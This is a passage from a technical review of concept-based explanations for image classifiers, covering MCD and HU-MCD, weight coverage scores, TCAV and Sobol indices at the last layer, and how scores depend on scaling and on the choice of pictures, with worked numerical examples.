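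In extreme cases, a token largely stops representing its own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large, well-trained transformers use a few patch tokens with unusually long vectors to store information about the whole picture. One such token predicted the picture's class much better than an ordinary token did. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), these tokens appear mainly in uniform areas, such as plain backgrounds. A bright patch of empty sky on a heatmap could therefore reflect an object elsewhere. How often this happens depends on the model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) found a distinct group of long vectors in OpenCLIP-B but almost none in DINOv2-B.

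Some transformers classify from a single summary vector, the class token. Their logits still split exactly into concepts, but not over positions. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) offers a partial solution. Each attention layer adds a weighted sum over tokens to the class token, so summing one patch's terms across these layers gives that patch's direct contribution. Splitting these contributions by concept would give a kind of heatmap, although the network's other layers also add terms that have no position. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that the method does not directly apply to some transformer variants, such as those that restrict attention to windows.

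Using Grad-CAM on a transformer also requires choosing which set of internal values to use in place of the grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists several options, including patch tokens and attention outputs, so two heatmaps called Grad-CAM may show different things.

### Segments instead of grid positions

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, object that MCD's heatmaps are blocky and don't follow the outlines of objects. Their method, HU-MCD, divides 400 training pictures per class into segments with the Segment Anything Model, which is trained to outline objects and their parts. It then groups the segments by their feature vectors and builds a subspace from each group, as MCD does.

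To obtain a segment's feature vector, the network must process an irregular shape without the rest of the picture. Filling the rest with grey could introduce misleading edges and colours. HU-MCD therefore uses masked convolutions, a technique by Balasubramanian and Feizi that passes a mask through the network along with the picture. Each layer discards values that depend only on hidden pixels and fills in the segment's border with averages of neighbouring visible pixels.

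This filling could erase the shape of a small, tightly outlined object such as a tyre. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore start the masking only after the first layer, so the network also processes a narrow band around the segment. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the picture, they shrink it first, because the outline of a large background could reveal the object in front of it.

Masking largely removes the uncertainty about location, because a segment's feature vector can depend only on the segment and the narrow band. But the network then processes the segment without its context. The segment's concept contributions add up to the logit for that segment alone, before the bias is added, and the segments' logits need not add up or average to the logit for the whole picture. MCD's heatmaps do divide the whole picture's logit exactly, but their locations are imprecise.

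### Testing concepts and explanations with people

Grobrügge and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Each of 41 participants answered 15 questions, five for each of three methods. Each question showed a picture with one region highlighted, and five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten examples. Participants decided which concept the region belonged to, and could choose up to three or none. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or scored below 20%, the level expected from guessing.

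| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the correct concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable concepts with a description of their own | 61% | 38% | 38% |

With 205 answers per method, HU-MCD's lead in matching is too large to be due to chance. MCD's concepts were often recognisable individually but hard to tell apart. This may be because the researchers required at least five MCD concepts per class, which could have split some broad concepts into similar ones.

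The segments probably explain much of HU-MCD's advantage. The segmentation model learned from outlines that people drew, so it produces regions that people find natural. The questions never involved the classifier's prediction, so clear, consistent segments could score well even if the classifier did not use them. Grobrügge and colleagues test faithfulness separately, by deleting and inserting concepts.

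The crowd workers in the 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues instead gave their opinions of two explanations of a prediction, presented as coming from "Robot A" and "Robot B". They rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. An explanation had up to four pictures, each highlighting the top 20% of pixels in a heatmap, and could include concept names. At least 40 workers gave 200 ratings for each comparison. Workers preferred concept explanations not only to single neurons but also to class activation maps and Grad-CAM, on average and for every network. Some workers preferred the single heatmap because it was simpler.

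In another experiment, both robots used the same kind of explanation, but one was always ResNet50 and the other was AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 or a mirrored ResNet50. With concept explanations, the workers tended to find ResNet50 more reasonable than the three weaker networks and about as reasonable as the mirrored one. Concept explanations revealed the difference between ResNet50 and the weaker networks better than class activation maps did, and about as well as Grad-CAM or slightly better.

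Zhou and colleagues conclude that their explanations are more faithful as well as easier to interpret, but the ratings mainly support the second claim. An explanation that named a bed and pillows for every bedroom would probably look reasonable, whatever the network had used. If a network relied on an airplane concept to predict a crosswalk, a faithful explanation would look unreasonable. Zhou and colleagues also attribute a low rating to the explanation when they compare explanations of the same network, but to the network when they compare different networks. Comparing networks does provide some evidence of faithfulness, since explanations unrelated to the networks could not have revealed which one was better, but it can detect only a broad difference in quality.

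Comparing heatmaps with human outlines has a similar limitation. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) made this comparison for concepts in Broden, the collection of labelled pictures that Interpretable Basis Decomposition uses. With ResNet50, on average 15% of the heatmaps' intensity fell inside the outlined concept (23% for objects and 7% for object parts). Two methods that match concepts to single neurons averaged 15% and 12%. These low figures could mean that the heatmaps are imprecise, or that the network recognises the concepts partly from their surroundings.

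A simulatability test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do. A plausible but wrong explanation should lead to wrong predictions. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) automates this test for text classifiers by using language models in place of people. The language model first reads a description of the task, which may include the most important concepts for each class. In some versions it then sees examples with the classifier's predictions, with or without concept contributions. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts that come with no explanation.

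The researchers ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first overall, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Principal component analysis ranked below giving no explanation. Two Gemini models gave similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments.

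Explanations had no clear benefit when the simulator was given the class names, probably because it could classify the examples itself. They clearly helped when labels such as "Class_0" replaced the names. Adding contributions for individual examples had no detectable benefit once the simulator had the global importance of each concept.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that people might rank the methods differently, and they did not test image classifiers or heatmaps. People can also predict a model's output without knowing what produced it. If pictures of basketball players always show both a ball and a jersey, an explanation based on the ball would lead to the same predictions as one based on the jersey, until a picture showed one without the other.

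## A global score from the classifier's weights

Contributions and heatmaps explain one picture at a time. Splitting the class weight vector w, which is the same for every picture, gives a score for the whole class. Vielhaben and colleagues use this split to calculate a global relevance for each concept and a single number for how much of w the concepts cover together. Once the concepts have been learned, calculating these numbers requires no pictures, whereas other global scores average contributions over a dataset. But neither number reflects how often or how strongly a concept appears.

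### Splitting the weight vector

MCD splits the class weight vector in the same way as a feature vector:

w = w^1 + w^2 + … + w^n + w^⊥

Here w^l lies in concept l, and w^⊥ is at right angles to all the concepts. The global relevance of concept l is |w^l|/|w|, the length of its part relative to the length of w. Weight coverage is

η = 1 − |w^⊥|²/|w|²,

which is the share of the squared length of w that lies in the span of the concepts. It ranges from 0 to 1.

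Vielhaben and colleagues call η a completeness score, but it is separate from additivity, which holds even if the concepts cover only a tenth of w.

In the running example, w = (1, 1, −1) has a squared length of 3.

| Part | Vector | Length relative to w | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.144 | 0.021 |
| c2 | (0.75, 1, 0) | 0.722 | 0.521 |
| Cross term | | | 0.125 |
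| Both concepts | (1, 1, 0) | 0.816 | 0.667 |
| Residual | (0, 0, −1) | 0.577 | 0.333 |

η is therefore 2/3. The squared shares of c1 and c2 add up to only 0.542, because the two concepts overlap. The squared length of a sum of two vectors includes twice their dot product, here 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, or 0.125 of the total. This cross term comes from both concepts jointly.

### Which scores add up to the coverage

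For orthogonal concepts, the squares of the relative lengths |w^l|/|w| sum to η. Vielhaben and colleagues mistakenly state that the lengths themselves do. If the concepts were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each would have a relative length of 0.577, and the lengths would sum to 1.15, although a share can't exceed 1. The squares are 1/3 each and sum to 2/3, which is η. With n orthogonal concepts of equal relevance, the lengths sum to √(nη), so the discrepancy grows with the number of concepts. The mistake doesn't change the ranking of the concepts, but it matters to anyone who reads the lengths as percentages.

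Grobrügge and colleagues adopt the same global score for HU-MCD, their version of MCD that uses image segments, and write that summing the scores reproduces the classifier's weights. The vectors w^l and w^⊥ sum to w, but their lengths cannot reproduce w because a length has no direction.

For oblique concepts, even the squares don't sum to η, and a single concept's share can exceed 1. With the weights (1, 2, −1), the parts are −0.5 units of c1 and 2.5 units of c2. Their shares of the squared length are 0.04 and 1.04, and adding the cross term of −0.25 gives an η of 0.83.

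One way to restore the sum is to score each concept by w^l·w/|w|², which gives it half of every cross term it takes part in. In the running example, c1 scores 0.083 and c2 scores 0.583, for a total of 2/3. With the weights (1, 2, −1), c1 scores −0.083 and c2 scores 0.917. These scores always sum to η, but a negative score is hard to interpret as a share of the weights.

Lengths also don't show whether a concept counts for or against the class. Reversing the sign of every weight would reverse the sign of every contribution to the logit but leave all the global relevances and η unchanged.

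### Disagreement between global and local scores

MCD splits φ to calculate local relevance and w to calculate global relevance. With oblique concepts, the two methods can give different results, as they did for a single picture. In the running example, c2 has five times the global relevance of c1, but locally c1 contributes 8 and c2 contributes 7.

The picture's mix of concepts is only part of the reason. One unit of c1 adds 1 to the logit and one unit of c2 adds 1.4, so c2's advantage per unit is much smaller than the global scores suggest. A concept can even have a global relevance of zero and still affect the logit. If w were (0.6, 0.8, 0), it would consist entirely of c2, so c1's global relevance would be zero. But a picture with 10 units of c1 and nothing else would have a logit of 6 before the bias, and c1's local relevance would be the full 6.

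Projecting w onto each concept separately would be a better way to get a score that matches the local one. The length of this projection is the most that the concept's part of φ can add to the logit per unit of its length. It is 1 for c1 and 1.4 for c2, the same as the concept weights in ICE. These projections don't sum to η either, because the overlap between the concepts counts more than once.

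### Principal angles

The cross terms depend on the angles between the parts of w. Vielhaben and colleagues try to limit these terms with principal angles. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the first pair, and so on, until one of the subspaces has no dimensions left. Two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at 5° have principal angles of 0°, along the line they share, and 5°.

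Vielhaben and colleagues claim that the angle between w^k and w^l must lie between the smallest and largest principal angles of the two concepts. Only the lower limit is correct. For example, if the concepts are two planes that share a line, a vector along that line in one plane can be at right angles to a vector in the other, even when the largest principal angle is less than 90 degrees.

The claim also fails for planes that share only the zero vector, as MCD requires. In four dimensions, suppose one plane contains the first two axes, and the second plane is obtained by tilting the first axis 5° toward the third and the second axis 5° toward the fourth. Both principal angles are then 5°. The vector w could be the sum of (1, 0, 0, 0) from the first plane and (0, 0.996, 0, 0.087) from the second, which are at right angles. Its squared length is then 2, while the formula of Vielhaben and colleagues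 gives 3.99 or more.

The rule can also fail for single directions. The only principal angle between c1 and c2 is 53°, but with the weights (1, 2, −1), the parts of w are 127° apart because one of them points opposite to its concept's direction.

A weaker statement does hold. If θ is the smallest principal angle, then

|w^k·w^l| ≤ cos θ × |w^k| × |w^l|,

so the angle between the parts lies between θ and 180° − θ. Aldaz (2013), in *Strengthened Cauchy-Schwarz and Hölder inequalities*, gives a proof that the factor in this inequality is below 1 whenever two such subspaces share only the zero vector. *Modulus of conically averaged mappings and its applications to angles* (2026) derives an explicit formula for the smallest angle, also known as the Dixmier angle.

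The correct limits are often too wide to be useful. For the two tilted planes, they allow a squared length anywhere from 0.01 to 3.99. Vielhaben and colleagues report average angles of about 68° for MCD's concepts, but these averages don't show whether the limits are narrow enough to be useful there, because the first angle can be small even when the average is large. Their formula, the square root of the mean squared angle, gives an average of 68° for 43 angles of 69° and one of 5°.

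These limits aren't needed in practice, because anyone who can split w can also calculate the exact dot products between its parts. The formula for η doesn't use principal angles, so the mistake doesn't affect the published coverage values.

### Coverage is not a share of the logit

η can differ from the concepts' share of the logit before the bias. In the running example, the concepts contribute 15 to a logit of 13 before the bias, or 115%, while η is 67%. In the police van explanation, η was about 0.5, but the concepts contributed more than the whole logit before the bias because the residual's contribution was negative. Vielhaben and colleagues nevertheless describe η as the fraction of the model's prediction that the concepts jointly cover. Puścian (2026), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, applies MCD to SigLIP, a model that links pictures with text, and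 calls η the "fraction of logit from concepts".

η can be low even if the concepts account for everything the model does. Suppose the third feature of the running example is zero in every picture. The residual then never contributes anything, and the two concepts reproduce every logit exactly, but η is still 2/3.

The gradient for a weight in the final layer is proportional to its feature, so an unused weight, whose feature is always zero, has zero gradient. It keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it towards zero, which raises η towards 1 without changing any prediction. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) proves a related result for the first layer of certain networks, where weight decay makes the weights on irrelevant inputs shrink exponentially.

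η can also be high when the residual matters a great deal. Let w = (1, 1, −0.1), and let the third feature range from −100 to 100. The squared length of w is 2.01, of which the concepts cover 2, so η is 0.995. But the residual can raise or lower the logit by 10. A picture with the feature vector (11, 4, 100) has a logit of 5 before the bias, and one with (11, 4, −100) has a logit of 25, although the concepts contribute 15 in both.

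What η does provide is a limit on the residual's contribution, which can be at most

|φ^⊥| × |w| × √(1 − η),

where φ^⊥ is the residual part of the feature vector. In the last example, this is 100 × 1.418 × 0.0705 = 10, so the residual reaches the limit. The square root makes the limit looser than η might suggest. At η = 0.5, the residual part of w is still 71% as long as w itself. Only at η = 1 does the residual have no effect on any possible feature vector.

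In special cases, η is a share of the logit or of its variance. When a feature vector points in the same direction as w, η is the share of its logit that comes from the concepts. If all the features were uncorrelated and varied equally across pictures, η would be the share of the logit's variance that came from the concepts, but real features vary by different amounts and are often correlated.

### Rescaling the features

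The two examples with a third feature are extreme, but rescaling features can produce a similar effect in any network. Multiplying a feature by a number and dividing its weight by the same number leaves every logit unchanged. If the number is positive, a ReLU network can often implement this rescaling in its earlier weights, because scaling the input to a ReLU scales its output equally.

| Third feature multiplied by | φ | w | c1, c2 and residual | η |
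|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (11, 4, 0.2) | (1, 1, −10) | 8, 7, −2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | (11, 4, 2) | (1, 1, −1) | 8, 7, −2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | (11, 4, 20) | (1, 1, −0.1) | 8, 7, −2 | 0.995 |

All three networks make the same predictions for the same reasons, but η ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. Adding the same vector to every class's weights can also change η, even though it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Adding (0, 0, 1) would turn w into (1, 1, 0) and raise η to 1.

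Because the concepts remain at right angles to the residual, the contributions in the table don't change. Other rescalings can change them. For example, suppose a network has two features, the weights (1, 1) and a single concept along (1, 1), so that η is 1. For the feature vector (3, 1), the concept contributes the whole logit of 4. Doubling the first feature and halving its weight leaves the logit at 4, but the concept now points along (2, 1), the weights are (0.5, 1) and η is 0.64. The concept then contributes 5.2 and the residual −1.2. Local contributions therefore also depend on scale whenever rescaling changes which directions are at right angles to the concepts.

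Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, describes the general form of this freedom. Any invertible matrix can transform the features, and its inverse can transform the weights to compensate. When Cain applied such transformations to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of feature vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a small network for colour photographs, the average change was 0.05. The experiments didn't include concepts or η, but both depend on the same lengths and angles. Rescaling could also change which concepts MCD finds, since its clustering penalises large coefficients and its principal components depend on the variance of each feature.

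Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a converse. If two networks give identical scores to every input, an invertible linear transformation relates their final features, provided that the features and the class weights both span the whole space. These transformations can change η while preserving the network's behaviour, so η is not a property of behaviour alone. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about ordinary lengths and angles and proposes a different way to measure them.

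The particular network being explained has weights with definite values, but this doesn't establish that those values are a good scale for measuring importance. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found that regularisation, which includes weight decay, can determine the similarities that some linear models produce. By analogy, η may partly reflect the training recipe. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the freedom to rescale disappears when training fixes every vector's length at 1. Ordinary classifiers don't fix the length of their pooled feature vectors, so this argument doesn't apply to η in their case.

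Cain suggests whitening as one way to settle the scale. Whitening makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. η calculated on whitened features would be the same for every rescaled version of a network and would measure a share of the logit's variance. However, whitening requires a dataset, so the score would no longer come from the weights alone.

### How many concepts cover half of the weights

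Vielhaben and colleagues use η to compare how concisely different methods explain a class. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they chose the number of concepts that brought η to 0.5. The network was a retrained ResNet50 with 2,048 neurons in its last layer. The total dimensions in the table are approximate because they are the product of the two averages.

| Method | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions |
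|---|---|---|---|
| MCD with sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| The same, made orthogonal | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

They emphasise that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD to cover half of w, but PCA needs only 147 dimensions, while MCD's 4.8 concepts take up about 212. Both do better than chance, since 147 random directions would cover only about 7% of w on average and 212 would cover about 10%.

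The number of concepts is a weak measure of conciseness because η depends only on their combined span. Grouping the 147 PCA directions into five concepts would leave η unchanged. A single concept along w would do even better, with one dimension and an η of 1, but it would explain the class score only in terms of itself.

Vielhaben and colleagues recognise that coverage and counts cannot show whether MCD's subspaces are meaningful units, so they also examined example pictures for three classes. They judged the concepts from sparse subspace clustering to be moderately broad, but narrower than those from k-means. For PCA and the orthogonal version of MCD, they found one broad concept, while the rest were narrow and barely active. These findings favour sparse subspace clustering, but they are the researchers' own impressions, and participants in the study by Grobrügge and colleagues often could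 not tell MCD's concepts apart.

Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that requiring concepts to be at right angles prevents them from reflecting natural similarities. Their construction of the orthogonal version may add to the problem. It first selects the concept that covers most of w, then rotates each further concept to be at right angles to those already selected, so the first concept receives everything it shares with the others. In the running example, c2 comes first and covers 0.653, which leaves 0.013 for the rotated c1. If c1 came first, each would cover 0.333. The total is 2/3 either way, but the order determines whether only one concept appears important or both appear equally important.

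Grobrügge and colleagues instead based the number of clusters on the average number of segments in a picture. For the same ten classes, they report 11 to 20 clusters and coverage of 0.65 to 0.79. Airliner had the lowest values for both, and police van had the highest. This pattern is not surprising, because adding a concept can never reduce η. Without the dimensions of the concepts, the higher coverage doesn't show that HU-MCD's concepts are better than MCD's.

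### Comparing networks

Vielhaben and colleagues also compared coverage across three networks, with five concepts for the class "beach wagon" (an estate car) in each.

| Network | Neurons in the last layer | η for beach wagon | Accuracy on the ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original training | 2,048 | 0.89 | 80% |
| ResNet50, retrained | 2,048 | 0.49 | 84% |
| Swin transformer | 768 | 0.84 | 86% |

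The difference between the two ResNets also appeared in the average over the ten classes, where three concepts in the original network had a higher η than 30 concepts in the retrained one. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining produced a richer feature space, in which a few concepts cover less of what the classifier uses.

The retraining recipe makes this plausible. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) describes training on pictures that blend or combine several images. The network has to recognise every class present, making a separate yes-or-no decision for each. This may require more varied features than choosing one class per picture.

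But the recipe also changed the loss, the data augmentation and the optimiser, any of which could affect the scale of the features or the size of weights that have little effect on the outputs. The change of loss could also affect η through the part of the weights that all classes share. Softmax training usually keeps this part small, but it may grow when each class has its own yes-or-no decision. If the concepts for a single class didn't cover the shared part, η would fall even if they still captured what distinguishes the class. Comparing how well the concepts reproduce each network's outputs would help separate these explanations.

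The similar values for the original ResNet50 and the Swin transformer are also hard to interpret, because the transformer's feature space is smaller. If five concepts took up 220 dimensions in each network, 220 random directions would cover 11% of w in the ResNet and 29% in the transformer.

Vielhaben and colleagues also describe how broad the concepts are, but inconsistently. They first describe the original ResNet50's concepts, such as windows, wheels and the car roof, as narrower than those of the other two networks. In their summary, they say that the original ResNet50 and the transformer use broad concepts and the retrained network uses narrow ones. The measured coverage of the two ResNets differs greatly, but that doesn't establish which network bases its decisions on broader concepts.

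## Global scores from a dataset

A score based only on the weights doesn't reflect how often a concept occurs. Suppose a classifier adds 10 to a logit for each unit of "trophy" and 1 for each unit of "grass". If every picture contains one unit of grass but only one picture in a hundred contains a unit of trophy, trophy's score is ten times that of grass. Averaged over the pictures, however, trophy adds 0.1 to the logit and grass adds 1.

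*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) scores each concept by the absolute value of its weight, regardless of how common the concept is. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against the opposite mistake of judging a concept's importance by how strongly it is present and ignoring the weights. Averaging contributions over a dataset accounts for both the weights and how strongly each concept is present. For a concept with a single direction, the mean contribution is the mean amount of the concept multiplied by c_l·w.

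### Four ways to summarise contributions

The table shows four pictures of one class, starting with the running example. The class weights are (1, 1, −1), as before.

| Picture | Feature vector | c1 | c2 | Residual | Logit before the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (11, 4, 2) | 8 | 7 | −2 | 13 |
| B | (0, 4, 0) | −3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| C | (0, 4, 6) | −3 | 7 | −6 | −2 |
| D | (1, 4, 0) | −2 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

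Four common-sense summaries of these contributions disagree about which concept matters most.

| Score | c1 | c2 | Residual | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution | 0 | 7 | −2 | What makes up the class's typical score? |
| Mean absolute contribution | 4 | 7 | 2 | Which concepts move the score most, in either direction? |
| Maximum contribution | 8 | 7 | 0 | Does a concept ever matter a great deal? |
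| Share of logit variance | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 | Why do some pictures score higher than others? |

The means add up to 5, the mean logit before the bias, so this score is additive. But c1 gets a mean of 0 because its positive and negative contributions cancel, even though it made the largest single contribution. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) instead averages a concept's relevance first and then takes the absolute value, which would still give c1 a score of 0. It also averages only over images that contain the concept, so a rare concept can score as high as a common one.

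The maximum helps find rare shortcuts. If a watermark adds 20 to the logit in one picture out of a thousand and nothing in the rest, its mean contribution is only 0.02. However, the maximum depends on a single picture, which may be an outlier.

A concept's share of the logit variance is Cov(r^l, y)/Var(y), where r^l is the concept's contribution and y is the logit. The shares of all the concepts and the residual sum to 1, because y is the sum of their contributions and a constant bias. Each share is the slope of a regression line that predicts the contribution from the logit. In the example, if one picture's logit is a point higher than another's, the line predicts that c1's contribution is 0.77 points higher. c2's share is 0 because it adds the same amount, 7, to every picture's logit.

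A share can be negative if a concept tends to contribute less when the logit is high, and the other shares then sum to more than 1. A concept's share also increases when its contribution varies together with those of other concepts, because Cov(r^l, y) includes the covariance of r^l with every other contribution.

Changing the baseline shifts a concept's contribution by the same amount in every picture. This can change the first three scores but not the share of variance. For example, with a baseline of (3, 4, 0), c2 would contribute 0 to all four pictures. Adding the same vector to every class's weights can change all four scores, so scores computed from contributions to the margin are better for showing what separates two classes.

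### TCAV scores at the last layer

TCAV is computed over a dataset, but at a linear head it can only be 0 or 1, whatever pictures the user chooses. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the score is 1 exactly when the concept vector has a positive dot product with w. In the running example, c1 and c2 both score 1, and the residual's direction scores 0. A concept with a weight of 0.001 would also score 1.

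Published scores for this layer can still fall between 0 and 1 because researchers often average the scores from several concept vectors, a procedure that *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes. If 18 of 30 vectors for "stripes" had a positive dot product with w, the average would be 0.6. This would reflect uncertainty about the direction of "stripes", not the share of pictures in which stripes help.

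Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that collecting more examples of a concept may not stabilize its score. The concept vector becomes more stable, but if the concept has almost no effect on the class, a tiny change can still flip the sign of the directional derivative, S. They replace the yes-or-no vote for each picture with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls how sharply the score changes around zero. With α = 1, the scores of c1, c2 and the residual's direction would be 0.84, 0.92 and 0.16. The magnitude version of TCAV in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages the derivatives, which gives 1, 1.4 and −1, the concept weights from ICE. Both versions distinguish strong effects from weak ones, but at this layer neither depends on the class's pictures.

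Aslam and colleagues use this to save time. They propose computing TCAV at the last layer instead of at nearby earlier layers, where it needs a gradient for every picture. They measure agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two layers' scores. In the image classifiers they tested, agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before pooling, with large exceptions. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, it fell from 1.00 at one layer back to 0.24 at five layers back when they computed concept vectors as differences of means. The ImageNet test covered only one concept, stripes, in several animal classes.

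### Sobol indices at the last layer

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) scores concepts by how much they make the output vary. It finds the concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, multiplies the amount of each one by an independent random number between 0 and 1, and records how the output changes. A concept's score is its total Sobol index, which is the average variance of the output when only that concept's random number changes, divided by the variance when all of them change. The index includes the concept's interactions with other concepts.

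A linear head has no interactions. The logit of the altered features is b + m_1 r^1 + m_2 r^2 + …, where each m is one of the random numbers and has a variance of 1/12. Varying only m_l gives a variance of (r^l)²/12, and varying all of them gives the sum of such terms. The 1/12 cancels, so the index is

(r^l)² / Σ (r^k)².

For the running example, this gives the same 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03 as before. Leaving out the residual, as CRAFT does, would change the indices of c1 and c2 to 0.57 and 0.43. Squaring removes the sign and also exaggerates differences, since a contribution twice as large gets an index four times as large.

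The Sobol index divides up the variance that the method creates by weakening concepts within a picture, while the share of logit variance divides up the variance between real pictures. Averaged over pictures A to D, the Sobol indices are 0.22 for c1, 0.68 for c2 and 0.10 for the residual. Concept c2 has the highest index even though it explains none of the differences between the four pictures' logits.

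*FACE* (2025) uses Sobol indices instead of TCAV because the indices identified important concepts better in CRAFT's tests. TCAV is easy to outperform at a linear head, because it gives the same score to every concept with a positive weight.

Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether class-level concepts help people without heatmaps for individual pictures. Participants studied pictures along with a model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its decisions on new pictures. The table gives their accuracy relative to that of people who saw no explanations.

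| Task | Class-level concepts only | With concept heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Leaves | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In the first two tasks, most of the benefit came from the class-level concepts. Neither explanation helped with the fox task, which was designed around complicated errors. Class-level concepts may be least useful for understanding errors, because a concept that matters for most of a class might not matter for the pictures the model gets wrong.

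### Prevalence and reliability

In 2023, Fel and colleagues proposed class-level scores based on which concept is most important in each picture. A concept's prevalence is the share of pictures in which it is most important, and its reliability is the classifier's accuracy on those pictures. In the example, c1 is most important in picture A and c2 in the other three, so their prevalences are 25% and 75%.

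For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. The other concepts were the shape of a lemon wedge, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round yellow objects. When the pile was the most important concept, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. An average over the class would probably have hidden this weakness, because the pile was rarely the most important concept. But the 40% comes from at most 10% of the pictures, so it may be imprecise.

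Both scores count only the top concept in each picture. In picture A, c1 beats c2 by only 8 to 7, and a concept that came a close second in every picture would have a prevalence of zero. Low reliability also doesn't show that a concept caused the errors, since the concept might come first in pictures that are difficult for other reasons.

Fel and colleagues also use the full list of concept contributions for each picture. They arrange the pictures on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar points close together, and colour each picture by its most important concept. They call the result a strategic cluster graph. Pictures close together on the map have similar concept contributions, but may not have similar feature vectors. For "espresso", the groups correspond to foam, latte art, transparent cups, cup handles and the coffee itself.

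The groups can help explain errors. The classifier labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape. These two errors might need different fixes, although both are false positives for the lemon class.

### Concepts that different tasks use

The same kind of score can compare tasks. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to DINOv2, the vision transformer for which they trained a dictionary of 32,000 concepts. They used linear probes (linear layers trained on the features of a fixed network) for three tasks: classifying pictures, dividing them into labelled regions (segmentation) and estimating depth.

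If Z holds the amounts of the concepts, D their directions and W a probe's weights, the outputs are approximately ZDWᵀ. The matrix W′ = DWᵀ gives the change in each output per unit of each concept. Fel, Wang and colleagues write their importance score as E(Z)W′, which is a sum over all concepts. A single concept's score is its term in that sum, which is its mean amount times its entry in W′. This is the mean contribution from the start of this section.

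A concept's mean amount depends on how often it is active and how strong it is when active. In DINOv2, concepts that were rarely active tended to be stronger when they were. Three concepts were weakly active across the dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, right or bottom. Concepts like these can have a sizeable mean contribution without helping to tell pictures apart, as c2 does in the example.

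Classification used a larger part of the dictionary than segmentation, which used more than depth estimation. Fel, Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the classification probe has many more independent outputs. The 100 most important concepts for each task were more similar to one another than randomly chosen concepts were.

For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three concepts was active almost everywhere except on the animal. It disappeared when the researchers removed the animal, so it was not a simple background detector. They call such concepts "Elsewhere" concepts. Masking random parts of the pictures showed that the animal affected these concepts most. A heatmap of an Elsewhere concept would highlight the background, even though the evidence came from the animal.

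In segmentation, all of the top 50 concepts followed the outlines of objects. For depth, the researchers altered pictures to remove particular clues, for example by blurring shadows or distorting perspective. The important concepts fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture, though many responded to more than one clue.

Fel, Wang and colleagues call the mean contribution the optimal measure for linear probes, based on the theorem in the 2023 paper. That theorem is about ranking concepts within one picture. A ranking by class means can be wrong for a particular picture, as it is for picture A, where c1 contributes more than c2.

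### How the choice of pictures changes the answer

The pictures used to score the concepts can differ from those used to find them. Changing only the scoring pictures leaves every individual contribution the same, but it can reverse the global ranking. Suppose we add four pictures from other classes to pictures A to D. Each new picture has the feature vector (0, 0, 2), contains neither concept, and has a logit of −2 before the bias.

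| Pictures | Variance share of c1 | Variance share of c2 | Variance share of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| A to D and four from other classes | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

c2 goes from last place to first. If it stood for stripes and the class was "zebra", it would explain none of the differences between zebras but much of the difference between zebras and other animals. The balance of the sample matters too. In a dataset with a thousand equally common classes, only one picture in a thousand is a zebra, so the variance of the zebra logit may mostly reflect differences among the other pictures.

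To investigate errors, it helps to compare them with correct predictions. Suppose the network misclassified picture C and got the other three right.

| Mean contribution | c1 | c2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pictures (A, B and D) | 1 | 7 | −0.7 |
| Misclassified picture (C) | −3 | 7 | −6 |
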